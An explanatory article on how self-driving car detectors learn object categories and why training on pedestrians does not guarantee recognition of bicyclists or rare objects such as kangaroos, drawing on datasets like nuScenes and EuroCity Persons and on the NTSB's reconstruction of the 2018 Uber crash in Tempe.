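# Categories missing from self-driving training data: bicyclists, kangaroos and other rare objects

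## How does a self-driving car learn to recognise a kind of object?

A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and types. Its main component is a detector, a trained model that locates objects and assigns each a category, such as car or pedestrian. Engineers train the detector on many labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Those examples largely determine what the detector can recognise.

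Nobody can collect examples of everything that might appear on a road, so engineers sometimes treat one kind of object as a special case of another, such as a bicyclist as a kind of pedestrian or a kangaroo as a kind of large animal. They then assume that examples of the broader or similar category will be enough to train the car. This belief, called the subcase assumption, can cause a car to miss an object or misjudge it.

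### From sensor readings to the brake

Driving software usually has four parts: sensing, perception, planning and control. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, further divides the work of following other road users into detection, tracking and prediction. The software goes through all of these stages when, for example, a bicyclist is riding ahead of the car at dusk.

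A self-driving car first senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space. Radar measures distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain and fog. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, assigns geometry mainly to lidar, velocity to radar, and meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light or the text of a sign, to cameras. At this stage the car's data on the bicyclist consist only of a patch of pixels, a cluster of lidar points and a moving radar return.

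The detector converts these readings into a box with a position, a size and a category. A tracker matches the box to boxes from earlier moments and gives them all the same identity number, so the software has a history of that bicyclist and can estimate their speed and direction. A predictor uses this history, the road layout and the movements of other road users to forecast where the bicyclist will go next. The planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the bicyclist's predicted path, and the control software carries out the plan. If the bicyclist is predicted to cross the car's path, the car brakes.

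The category can matter when the car forecasts where an object will go. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, moving bicycles average 4 metres per second and moving pedestrians 1.3, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), a difference of about eight metres over three seconds. A predictor that relied on typical speeds would place a bicyclist misclassified as a pedestrian far from their actual future position, though a good speed estimate from the tracker can correct for this.

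Stratil and colleagues point out that errors in one stage also affect later stages. If the detector never reports a bicyclist, the tracker and planner cannot follow or avoid that bicyclist.

Companies have been merging these stages into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component combines camera, lidar and radar readings into objects, while a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

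The difference affects how easily engineers can find a gap in the training data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether Waymo's sensor component has identified all of it. A pure end-to-end network can have the same gaps, but it does not produce a list of objects to check.

### Training on boxes and a fixed list

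A detector learns from camera images or lidar scans in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and chosen its category from a fixed label list. The detector can output only the categories on that list. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with boxes in 23 categories, some of which had only a handful of examples. For the standard detection task, the team merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten.

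Label lists can differ even within one company's data. Waymo's public dataset has boxes for only four categories, which are vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. For a subset of 100,000 camera images, it also labels individual pixels in 28 categories, including "ground animal" and "bird". A detector trained only on the boxes cannot output "animal", even when its cameras record one.

During training, the detector processes an image and outputs boxes with a score for each category. A formula called the loss measures how far this output is from the annotators' boxes, and the training procedure adjusts the detector's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. The procedure repeats these steps over the whole training set many times.

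Training also requires examples of what is not an object, which come from the rest of the image. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) describes how this works in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The detector's first stage proposes regions and estimates the probability that each contains any object at all. Its second stage refines the most promising regions and assigns categories. During training, a proposed region that does not overlap enough with any annotator's box counts as background, and the loss penalises the detector for reporting an object there.

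An unlabelled kangaroo at the roadside in a training image trains the detector to treat that shape as background, which is worse than teaching it nothing about kangaroos.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect by deleting labels at random from two well-annotated image collections, and accuracy fell as they deleted more. When they compared two training sets with the same number of remaining boxes, fewer images with complete labels gave better results than more images with partial ones. Leaving objects unlabelled therefore reduced accuracy by more than the loss of examples alone would. Because the deletions were random, every category kept some of its labels, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure what happens when a whole category has none.

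*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes objects that were present in the training images but unlabelled, which the detector has learned to ignore, from objects that were absent, which it has not learned to ignore. If the training images contained no kangaroos, the detector may still miss a kangaroo on the road, or it may report it as another kind of object. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) notes that a network shown an unfamiliar object has to choose from the categories it was trained on, and often does so with high confidence.

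### The confidence threshold

Each box comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. A low threshold lets through more false alarms, which can make a car brake unnecessarily, while a high one removes more real objects. A detector might locate an unfamiliar animal quite well but give its box a score of 0.3, and a system with a higher threshold would then discard it.

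*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) warns against reading a softmax score as the chance of being right, for example by taking 0.9 to mean 90 percent. Softmax is a common scoring method that makes the scores of all the categories add up to 1, which assumes that the label list is complete. If the only options are car, pedestrian, cyclist and background, a kangaroo's scores still have to add up to 1, and a high score for pedestrian may mean only that the other options fitted worse.

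### Test scores and what they leave out

A detector can do well on the images used to train it and badly on new ones, so engineers hold some recordings back for testing. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the nuScenes team used 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation (comparing versions during development) and 150 for the final test. All the scenes came from Boston and Singapore and share one label list. Testing on held-back scenes can therefore show whether a model has merely memorised its training images, but it can't reveal what is missing from the whole collection.

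Most test scores are based on recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Both need a rule for when a detector's box counts as correct. Waymo's *2D Detection* challenge divides the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box by the total area the two cover, and requires a result of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The nuScenes benchmark instead uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

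Suppose a small test set contains four bicyclists, and the detector labels four boxes "cyclist". The table lists the boxes by the detector's confidence, from highest to lowest.

| Confidence | Is a bicyclist there? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.70 | No, a signpost | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
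| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector finds two of the four bicyclists and raises no false alarms. At 0.5, it finds three but also mistakes a signpost for a bicyclist. No threshold would find the fourth, because the detector produced no box for that bicyclist.

Average precision combines the results at all thresholds into one number from 0 to 1. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, AP = ∫ p(r) dr, where p(r) is the precision at recall r. In the example, each bicyclist accounts for 0.25 of recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.69. Benchmarks usually calculate average precision for each category and report the mean.

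If a test image contains a kangaroo, the annotators draw no box around it, because the label list has no entry for kangaroos. If the detector misses the animal, its scores don't change. If it reports a cyclist instead, that counts as a false alarm and lowers its precision, so the detector scores better by ignoring the kangaroo than by detecting it under the wrong name. If the collection contains no kangaroos, even this false alarm cannot occur. The score is an average over the categories on the list, so a category missing from both the training and the test data cannot lower it.

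Merging categories can also hide a detector's weakness. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) criticises the nuScenes benchmark for counting adults, children, construction workers and police officers together as pedestrians, when most of the group are adults. If a test set had 990 adults and 10 police officers, a detector that found every adult but no officers would have a pedestrian recall of 0.99.

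### The long tail and the operational design domain

Kangaroos, loose furniture and strollers belong to the long tail, the many kinds of object that are each rare but together turn up regularly. Peri and colleagues calculate that the most common category in the nuScenes dataset has 1,670 times as many annotations as the rarest.

There is no agreed point where the tail begins. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks driving situations from most to least common and starts the tail where the running total reaches 80 percent. That rule puts ordinary night driving in the tail, because 88 percent of the scenarios take place by day.

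*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter standard. The team searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs for rare and difficult situations, including a category for unusual objects such as animals and furniture. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept roughly 30 percent of those, leaving 0.03 percent of the original total. That is still about 300 miles in every million, and Waymo reports driving millions of miles a week. The true share could be higher, because the filters relied on labels from Waymo's own software and may have missed objects that the software missed.

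The rare objects that matter depend on the car's operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to operate. A lack of kangaroos in the training data is a serious problem for a car driving outside Canberra, but not for one in Munich.

Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to specify the domain. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News (2026), they require cars to drive at least as well as a competent human. The draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. It also listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, as meeting records in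 GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026) show. The experts postponed a proposal to define animals as road users, partly because some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

Developers have to work out the list of labels from a description of the driving domain. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an open environment in full detail. If the domain is "rural roads in New South Wales", the training data will cover kangaroos only if someone on the team thinks of them and collects examples.

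### Missed, misnamed or misplaced

A perception system can fail on an object in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The detector may miss the object because it produces no box or because the box's confidence score is below the threshold. If the cause is a lack of training examples, the obvious remedy is to add labelled ones.

The detector may also find the object but misname it, for example by reporting a bicyclist as a pedestrian. Peri and colleagues consider this better than missing the object, and it usually is, because the planner still has something to avoid. The harm from a wrong name depends on how the predictor uses it.

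Finally, the system may name the object correctly but get its position wrong or predict the wrong path. The fault may lie in the distance calculation, the tracker or the predictor. If the software gets a kangaroo's distance wrong because it relies on a false assumption about where the animal's feet are, training on more labelled examples of kangaroos will not fix the error.

These failures can be hard to tell apart because one can cause another. Abrecht and colleagues describe detectors that find an object in some frames of a short video and lose it in others, although the scene has barely changed. The tracker then receives a history with gaps, so a detection error can later lead to a wrong speed or path. Which of these faults occurred has to be established before the bicyclist crashes or Volvo's trouble with kangaroos can be cited as proof of missing training examples.

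## Why does training on pedestrians not guarantee that bicyclists are recognised?

The subcase assumption comes naturally because it works in human reasoning, where each member of a category inherits the category's properties. Someone who learns that a jaywalker is a kind of pedestrian can conclude, without having seen one, that a jaywalker is a person, moves on foot and needs room.

A detector trained on pedestrians will respond to a bicyclist only to the extent that the bicyclist looks like the pedestrians in its training set.

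Strictly speaking, bicyclists are not pedestrians. WordNet, Princeton University's database of English word meanings, defines a pedestrian as "a person who travels by foot" (quoted in Infoplease's *Synonyms of pedestrian*), which excludes a person riding a bicycle. An engineer who treats bicyclists as pedestrians is using a looser category, such as "people on the road who are not in cars".

The definition also leaves out what a pedestrian looks like, which a camera-based detector relies on. HyperDic's *English > walker* lists WordNet's narrower kinds of pedestrian, including hikers, jaywalkers, marchers, ramblers and people who limp. These differ mainly in gait, purpose or respect for traffic law, and many would look alike in a single image. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. She counts as a pedestrian because she was travelling on foot,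 but her outline included the bicycle's wheels and frame.

### Detectors learn appearances

Much of the public evidence on riders comes from one European study. For *EuroCity Persons* (2019), Braun, Krebs and colleagues drove a car with a camera behind the windscreen through 31 cities in 12 countries, in all four seasons, by day and night. They kept one frame every four seconds from 53 hours of video. Annotators drew boxes by hand around more than 238,200 people in about 47,300 images. The daytime images contain 183,004 pedestrians and 18,216 riders, and the night images contain 35,309 pedestrians and 1,564 riders.

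The team divided each city's recordings into chunks of at least 20 minutes and used 60 percent of each chunk for training, 10 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing. It made the cuts only where the car was moving faster than 7 kilometres per hour, because a cut at a red light could have put the same person in both the training and the test images.

Braun and colleagues score detectors by their miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. Since it depends on the confidence threshold, they measure it at nine false-alarm rates, from 0.01 to 1 per image, and take the geometric mean:

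LAMR = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln m(f) )

Here m(f) is the miss rate at f false alarms per image, and LAMR is the log-average miss rate. The results below are percentages, and lower is better. They come from the study's standard test, which covers people more than 40 pixels tall who are less than 40 percent hidden.

Detectors also missed more people on foot when their appearance changed. With training sets of similar size, a detector trained on daytime images had a miss rate of 14.5 by day and 33.4 at night, while one trained on night images had a miss rate of 18.6 at night. Geography mattered less. In cities such as Prague and Budapest, a detector trained on images from further west had a miss rate of 11.2, against 9.2 for one trained on local images. The team repeated that comparison over 20 different divisions of the data and found the regional effect statistically significant.

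The choice of detector also matters. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained several detectors on CityPersons, a dataset from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on Caltech, a dataset from Los Angeles. Four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians had more than double the miss rate they had when trained on Caltech itself. A general-purpose detector, Cascade R-CNN, did about as well as when it was trained on Caltech. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the specialised designs had become too closely fitted to particular datasets. Poor transfer between appearances is therefore a common risk but not inevitable, so engineers have to measure how well a detector trained on pedestrians recognises riders.

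### Four treatments of a rider

A detector learns different things about riders depending on whether the training set leaves them out, includes them without a label, labels them as pedestrians, or gives them their own label.

Cross-entropy, a common training loss, assigns each region of an image a penalty of −ln p, where p is the detector's score for the correct answer according to the annotations. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. Suppose a partly trained detector scores a region containing a bicyclist 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for background. If the label list also has a rider category, suppose the scores are 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.1 for rider and 0.3 for background.

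| Treatment of riders | "Correct" answer for the region | Penalty | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None, because no such region exists | None | Nothing specific to riders |
| Present but unlabelled | Background | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | Lowers the pedestrian score for rider shapes |
| Merged into "pedestrian" | Pedestrian | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 | Raises the pedestrian score for rider shapes |
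| Labelled separately | Rider | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | Raises the rider score and lowers the other two |

A detector trained without examples of bicyclists may still label one as a pedestrian because of the head and shoulders, or it may miss the bicyclist.

When bicyclists appear in the training images without labels, training discourages the detector from relying on any resemblance between them and pedestrians. In the example, the detector found the bicyclist but classified it as a pedestrian, and the loss penalised the detection because the bicyclist had no label.

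Like Yang and colleagues, Braun and colleagues deleted labels at random, using their own images of people in traffic. Their standard detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, had a miss rate of 9.4 with all the labels. Deleting a quarter of the labels raised it to 11.7, while training on three quarters of the data with the labels intact raised it only to 10.0. Having fewer examples therefore accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the 2.3-point increase. The other 1.7 points probably come from the unlabelled people, whom the training procedure used as examples of background.

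Results from a second detector in the study, R-FCN, support that explanation. The team trained it with and without hard example mining, which concentrates training on the regions with the highest loss. Correctly detecting an unlabelled person produces a high loss because the missing label makes the detection count as an error. Deleting a quarter of the boxes raised the miss rate by 3.0 points with hard example mining and by 1.7 points without it. As in Yang and colleagues' test, many labels remained, so leaving every rider unlabelled could well do more damage.

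Some teams instead mark riders as areas to ignore. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) did this in *CityPersons* when they trained pedestrian detectors on their dataset. The training procedure took no background examples from areas containing riders, so the detector received no penalty for reporting a rider. In the table's terms, this is equivalent to leaving riders out. It avoids the harm of treating them as background, but it teaches the detector nothing about them.

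Ignoring doubtful areas measurably improves detection. Zhang and colleagues reduced the miss rate on Caltech by 1.33 points by ignoring areas where annotators could not tell whether a person was present or could not separate the people in a group. Braun and colleagues' detector got worse, from 9.4 to 10.9, when they stopped ignoring such areas.

### Unlabelled cyclists in the Udacity dataset

Riders can also go unlabelled by mistake, even when the dataset has a label for them. Roboflow (2020), a company that makes computer-vision tools, audited a dataset from the online school Udacity that thousands of students were using to build an open-source self-driving car. Roboflow's staff checked the 15,000 images by hand and found problems in 4,986 (33 percent).

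Labels were missing for thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. Annotators had drawn no boxes in 217 images that contained cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. The audit also found boxes around nothing, duplicate boxes and boxes far too large for their objects, so the 33 percent figure includes more than missing labels.

The audit reports dozens of missing cyclists, compared with thousands of vehicles, but doesn't give the total number of cyclists in the dataset. Fifty missing labels would matter far more among 200 cyclists than among 5,000. Roboflow did not compare detectors trained on the faulty and the corrected labels, and the audit doesn't show that any company used the dataset in a car on public roads. It does show that a widely copied training set could leave cyclists unlabelled through years of student projects without its users intending it.

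Careful checking can considerably reduce annotation errors. Braun and colleagues had a separate team review every annotation, then compared the labels with a detector's output and estimated that annotators had missed 329 of about 48,000 pedestrians in the test set, or 0.7 percent.

### How far recognition carries over from walkers to riders

A bicyclist's head, shoulders and torso resemble a pedestrian's, but the legs and posture look different, and the bicycle adds a shape that pedestrians don't have. From directly ahead or behind, the bicycle is a thin vertical shape, and the camera records mostly the person. From the side, the wheels and frame take up much of the outline, and the bicyclist may be leaning forward. A detector trained on pedestrians should therefore recognise some bicyclists, and do so better from the front or back than from the side.

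An early analysis of detection errors fits this expectation. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) examined Checkerboards, then among the best detectors on the Caltech dataset, which used hand-designed image features instead of a neural network. They set the threshold to allow one false alarm in every ten images and manually grouped the 148 people the detector missed. Small and partly hidden people were known to be hard to detect, but cyclists and people seen from the side also received low scores.

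Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training set contained too few cyclists and too few pedestrians crossing the road, since most people in it were walking along the pavement, parallel to the car. They based this hypothesis on looking at the errors. If it is right, the failures on both groups had the same cause, and training on other pedestrians was not enough to prevent them.

Braun and colleagues measured this more directly by training one detector on pedestrians only and others with riders as an additional category. They gave each detector a lenient score, which ignores riders reported as pedestrians, and a strict score, which counts each such detection as a false alarm. The gap between the two scores indicates how often the detector confuses riders with pedestrians.

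| Training categories | Pedestrians, lenient | Pedestrians, strict | Riders, lenient | Riders, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only | 9.4 | 11.0 | not scored | not scored |
| Pedestrians and riders | 9.3 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Pedestrians and riders, with the vehicle in the rider's box | 9.4 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 12.2 |

The pedestrian-only detector lost 1.6 points under strict scoring because it reported some riders as pedestrians, so training on pedestrians does transfer partially to riders. The team did not score this detector on riders, so the share it would have found is unknown. A detector that reported a third of all riders as pedestrians and missed the rest would also have lost points under strict scoring.

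Adding a rider category reduced the strict miss rate for pedestrians from 11.0 to 10.3 and left the lenient miss rate almost unchanged. Braun and colleagues conclude that it helps to train a detector on categories it might otherwise confuse with its target. The improvement of 0.7 points is small, though, and they report only one score for each setting. In their regional experiments, which used less data, scores varied by 0.5 to 2.4 points depending on how the data was divided.

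The detector trained on both categories still mixed them up. Its strict miss rate for riders was 2.0 points higher than its lenient one. When the rider's box also included the bicycle or other vehicle, that gap narrowed to 1.1 points, but the lenient miss rate rose from 8.8 to 11.1. This may be because the vehicle helps distinguish riders from pedestrians, but a box that includes it varies more in shape and is harder to place accurately.

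### How a good overall score can hide missed riders

Merging riders into the pedestrian category gives the detector some examples of them. But a small group within a category, like the police officers in nuScenes, has little effect on the training loss or the test score.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 walkers and 200 riders, all labelled "pedestrian". The detector finds 9,700 of the walkers and 80 of the riders.

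| Group | Present | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 97.0% |
| Riders | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40.0% |
| All "pedestrians" | 10,200 | 9,780 | 420 | 95.9% |

Overall recall is an average of the recall for each group, weighted by the group's share of the test set:

R = (10,000/10,200) × 0.97 + (200/10,200) × 0.40 ≈ 0.959

Riders make up 2 percent of the people in the test set but 29 percent of the people the detector misses. If the detector found no riders, overall recall would still be 95.1 percent, and if it found every one, recall would be 97.1 percent. An engineer could easily attribute that difference of two percentage points to a different choice of threshold.

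If 2 percent of the person examples in the training data are riders, a detector can reach a low average loss by fitting walkers closely and riders poorly. Engineers can counter this by showing the detector riders more often or giving them a larger weight in the loss, but only if something in the data identifies which examples are riders.

Nobody can calculate the 40 percent in the table from a merged test set, where riders and people on foot are all labelled "pedestrian". Someone first has to mark which of the 10,200 people in the images are riding, or use an automatic search for variants that the labels do not distinguish.

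### What four pedestrian datasets count as a pedestrian

The most widely used pedestrian detection datasets have different rules for riders, so the same detector can score better or worse depending on which dataset its developers test it on.

KITTI, a German dataset recorded in a single city, labels pedestrians and cyclists separately. Ultralytics, a company that distributes detection software, lists KITTI's eight categories as car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous. The benchmark's page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, requires the same 50 percent overlap for pedestrians and cyclists, and does not count detections in areas marked "don't care" as false alarms.

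The Caltech pedestrian dataset has no rider category. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of 78 driving datasets, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) found four labels in Caltech's annotation files: "person", "people" for groups, "person?" for doubtful cases, and "person-fa". But Zhang and colleagues' 2016 analysis lists cyclists among the people the detector missed, which implies that annotators labelled at least some cyclists as persons.

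The CityPersons benchmark sorts about 35,000 people by posture. Pedestrians, who walk, run or stand, make up 83 percent, riders of bicycles and motorcycles 10 percent, and sitting people 5 percent. The rest are in unusual postures, such as stretching. In the benchmark's pedestrian test, detecting someone from the other three groups does not count as a mistake.

EuroCity Persons labels pedestrians and riders, and draws separate boxes around each rider and their vehicle. It also records the type of vehicle: bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle or wheelchair. A wheelchair user therefore counts as a rider, although people would often call them a pedestrian.

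| Dataset | Label for a person riding a bicycle | Effect on the pedestrian score |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Cyclist | Cyclists have a separate score |
| Caltech | No label of their own; some appear as "person" | A missed cyclist can count as a missed person |
| CityPersons | Rider, together with motorcyclists | None, because the test ignores riders |
| EuroCity Persons | Rider, with the type of vehicle | None under lenient scoring; a false alarm under strict scoring if the detector reports a pedestrian |

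A pedestrian detector that misses every cyclist would lose points on Caltech but not on CityPersons. A detector that reports every cyclist as a pedestrian would also lose no points on CityPersons, but it would do badly on EuroCity Persons under strict scoring. Readers therefore need to know how a benchmark labels cyclists before they can infer anything about bicyclist detection from a good pedestrian score.

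Huang and colleagues report that LLVIP, a collection of night images from raised surveillance cameras, labels riders, passengers and people squatting on the pavement all as "person". In one image, annotators drew a single box around a rider and a passenger.

The Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist dataset, recorded in Beijing, reverses the usual imbalance. Its training labels cover only cyclists, and only those who are taller than 60 pixels, almost fully visible and free of motion blur. Its validation and test labels also include pedestrians, tricyclists and motorcyclists. Without precautions, training treats the unlabelled pedestrians as background, and the detector is then tested on finding pedestrians. Huang and colleagues also found clearly visible riders without labels in the training images, next to labelled riders who barely stood out from their surroundings.

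Labels can be wrong even when the labelling rule is good. In EuroCity Persons, Huang and colleagues found a scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian, with no box for the scooter, and a motorcycle labelled as a scooter. These are individual examples, not an error rate, but they occur at the boundary between walking and riding, where annotators have to make an extra decision.

### The case for a separate cyclist category

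In December 2021, the self-driving software developer Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists published six guidelines for how self-driving cars should behave around cyclists. The first is that a car's perception system should identify cyclists as a distinct object class. *Argo AI releases guidelines for autonomous vehicle interactions with cyclists* (Butcher, 2021) reproduces the reasoning, which is mainly that cyclists move differently from pedestrians and scooter users.

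The second guideline calls for the car to use that information in prediction models made specifically for cyclists, which generate several possible paths for each one. A cyclist may ride between lanes of cars, slow down without stopping at a stop sign, get off and walk the bicycle, or swerve around a car door that suddenly opens. Even if the detector finds every rider, a predictor that receives only the label "pedestrian" cannot select such a model.

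The guidelines are recommendations from a company and an advocacy group, and they do not include measurements of how much a separate category helps. Waymo later became a partner of the League and endorsed its work on cyclist safety around self-driving cars, which includes guidelines on detecting all types of bicycles.

Argo AI and the League also recognised that a new category can have the same gap as the old one. The first guideline is to train on images that cover many positions, viewpoints, speeds and types of rider, as well as unusual machines such as recumbent bicycles, bicycles with trailers, electric bicycles and unicycles. A developer who labels 10,000 people on upright bicycles and assumes the detector will recognise someone lying back on a recumbent one is making the subcase assumption again, with "cyclist" in place of "pedestrian".

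### What splitting a category costs

Dividing road users into more categories leaves fewer examples of each. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* treats pedestrians and cyclists as separate tasks. *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation* (2020), a KITTI study of how to estimate three-dimensional boxes from camera images, reports that accuracy fluctuated far more for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. It attributes this to the number of training examples, which was 2,207 for pedestrians, 734 for cyclists and 14,357 for cars. That explanation is plausible, but people are also smaller than cars and their boxes are harder to place.

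EuroCity Persons suggests that the number of examples matters more than the imbalance between classes. Its training set has about ten times as many pedestrians as riders, yet the detector's lenient miss rates were similar, at 9.3 for pedestrians and 8.8 for riders. The training set holds 60 percent of the images, so it contains roughly 11,000 daytime riders, about 15 times as many as KITTI's 734 cyclists.

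Dividing riders into narrower categories would quickly remove that advantage. The same calculation gives about 940 riders in the night training images. An even split across the six vehicle types would leave fewer than 160 riders per type, and the real split is probably uneven. A separate category for wheelchair users at night might have only a handful of examples.

Splitting people into pedestrians and riders also creates a kind of error that cannot occur with a merged category. Suppose a detector scores a distant bicyclist 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.45 for rider and 0.10 for background, and the system discards any box whose best score is below 0.5. It would discard this box, even though the pedestrian and rider scores add up to 0.9. With a merged category, the same evidence could have produced a score of 0.9, and the system would have kept the box. Engineers can prevent this error by adding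 the scores of related categories before applying the threshold, or by using a detector that scores each category independently.

If annotators label riders separately from pedestrians, engineers can still merge the two categories for training, count them separately in testing, and compare the results. If annotators label both as "pedestrian", the engineers have to pay for a second round of annotation before they can find out how many bicyclists their detector misses.

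## Did self-driving systems miss bicyclists in practice?

In a hypothetical example of the subcase assumption, a team trains its car on pedestrians, leaves out bicyclists because they seem to be a kind of pedestrian, and later finds that the car cannot recognise them. No developer appears to have published a first-hand account of doing this.

Two early developers are known to have treated cyclists separately. Waymo's *Safely sharing the road with cyclists* (2016), published while Waymo was still a Google project, states that its cars recognised cyclists as "unique users of the road" and drove conservatively around them. Uber's test cars had a label for bicyclists by 2018. Another team could still have left cyclists out of its training data without anyone outside the company finding out.

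The closest real event is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, which some writers have linked to training data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) suggests that if pedestrians in the training examples are always at crosswalks, a system may learn to rely on the crosswalk to recognize them, just as a classifier that has seen only red apples might call a green one a pear. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) cites Tempe as a failure to recognize an imminent collision with a bicycle, and argues that training data serves as an unwritten specification of what the car should detect. A gap in the data could cause such a failure, but investigators of the crash identified other faults.

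### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from data the car had recorded. The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

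According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her until the crash, but its label and forecast of her path kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
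|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
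| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, a list of its earlier positions, and from a goal that depended on the object's label and location. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave objects labeled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

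Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Calculating a velocity from positions requires at least two of them:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions at times t₁ and t₂. After a change of label, the software had only one usable position, so it could not detect that the woman was walking across the road. It usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

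When the software kept a label long enough to start a new tracking history, the goal it assigned to that label caused a different error. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it classified the woman as a vehicle and expected her to continue along the left lane. At 2.5 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle and made the same prediction. On either path, she would have stayed safely beside the SUV.

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. A steady pedestrian label might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity as long as the label stayed the same. It could do this even away from a crosswalk, where it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road.

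A rough estimate from the NTSB's measurements suggests that the software could have used the discarded positions to predict the collision 3.9 seconds before impact. The woman had just entered the left lane at that point, and she was partly in the SUV's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. A straight-line forecast at that speed, made at 3.9 seconds, would have put her near the middle of the SUV's lane when the SUV arrived. At 3.9 seconds, the SUV was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's braking limits.

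### The braking design

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or required braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

In an emergency, Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over sooner. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression," to guard against false alarms. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if that would prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

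The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

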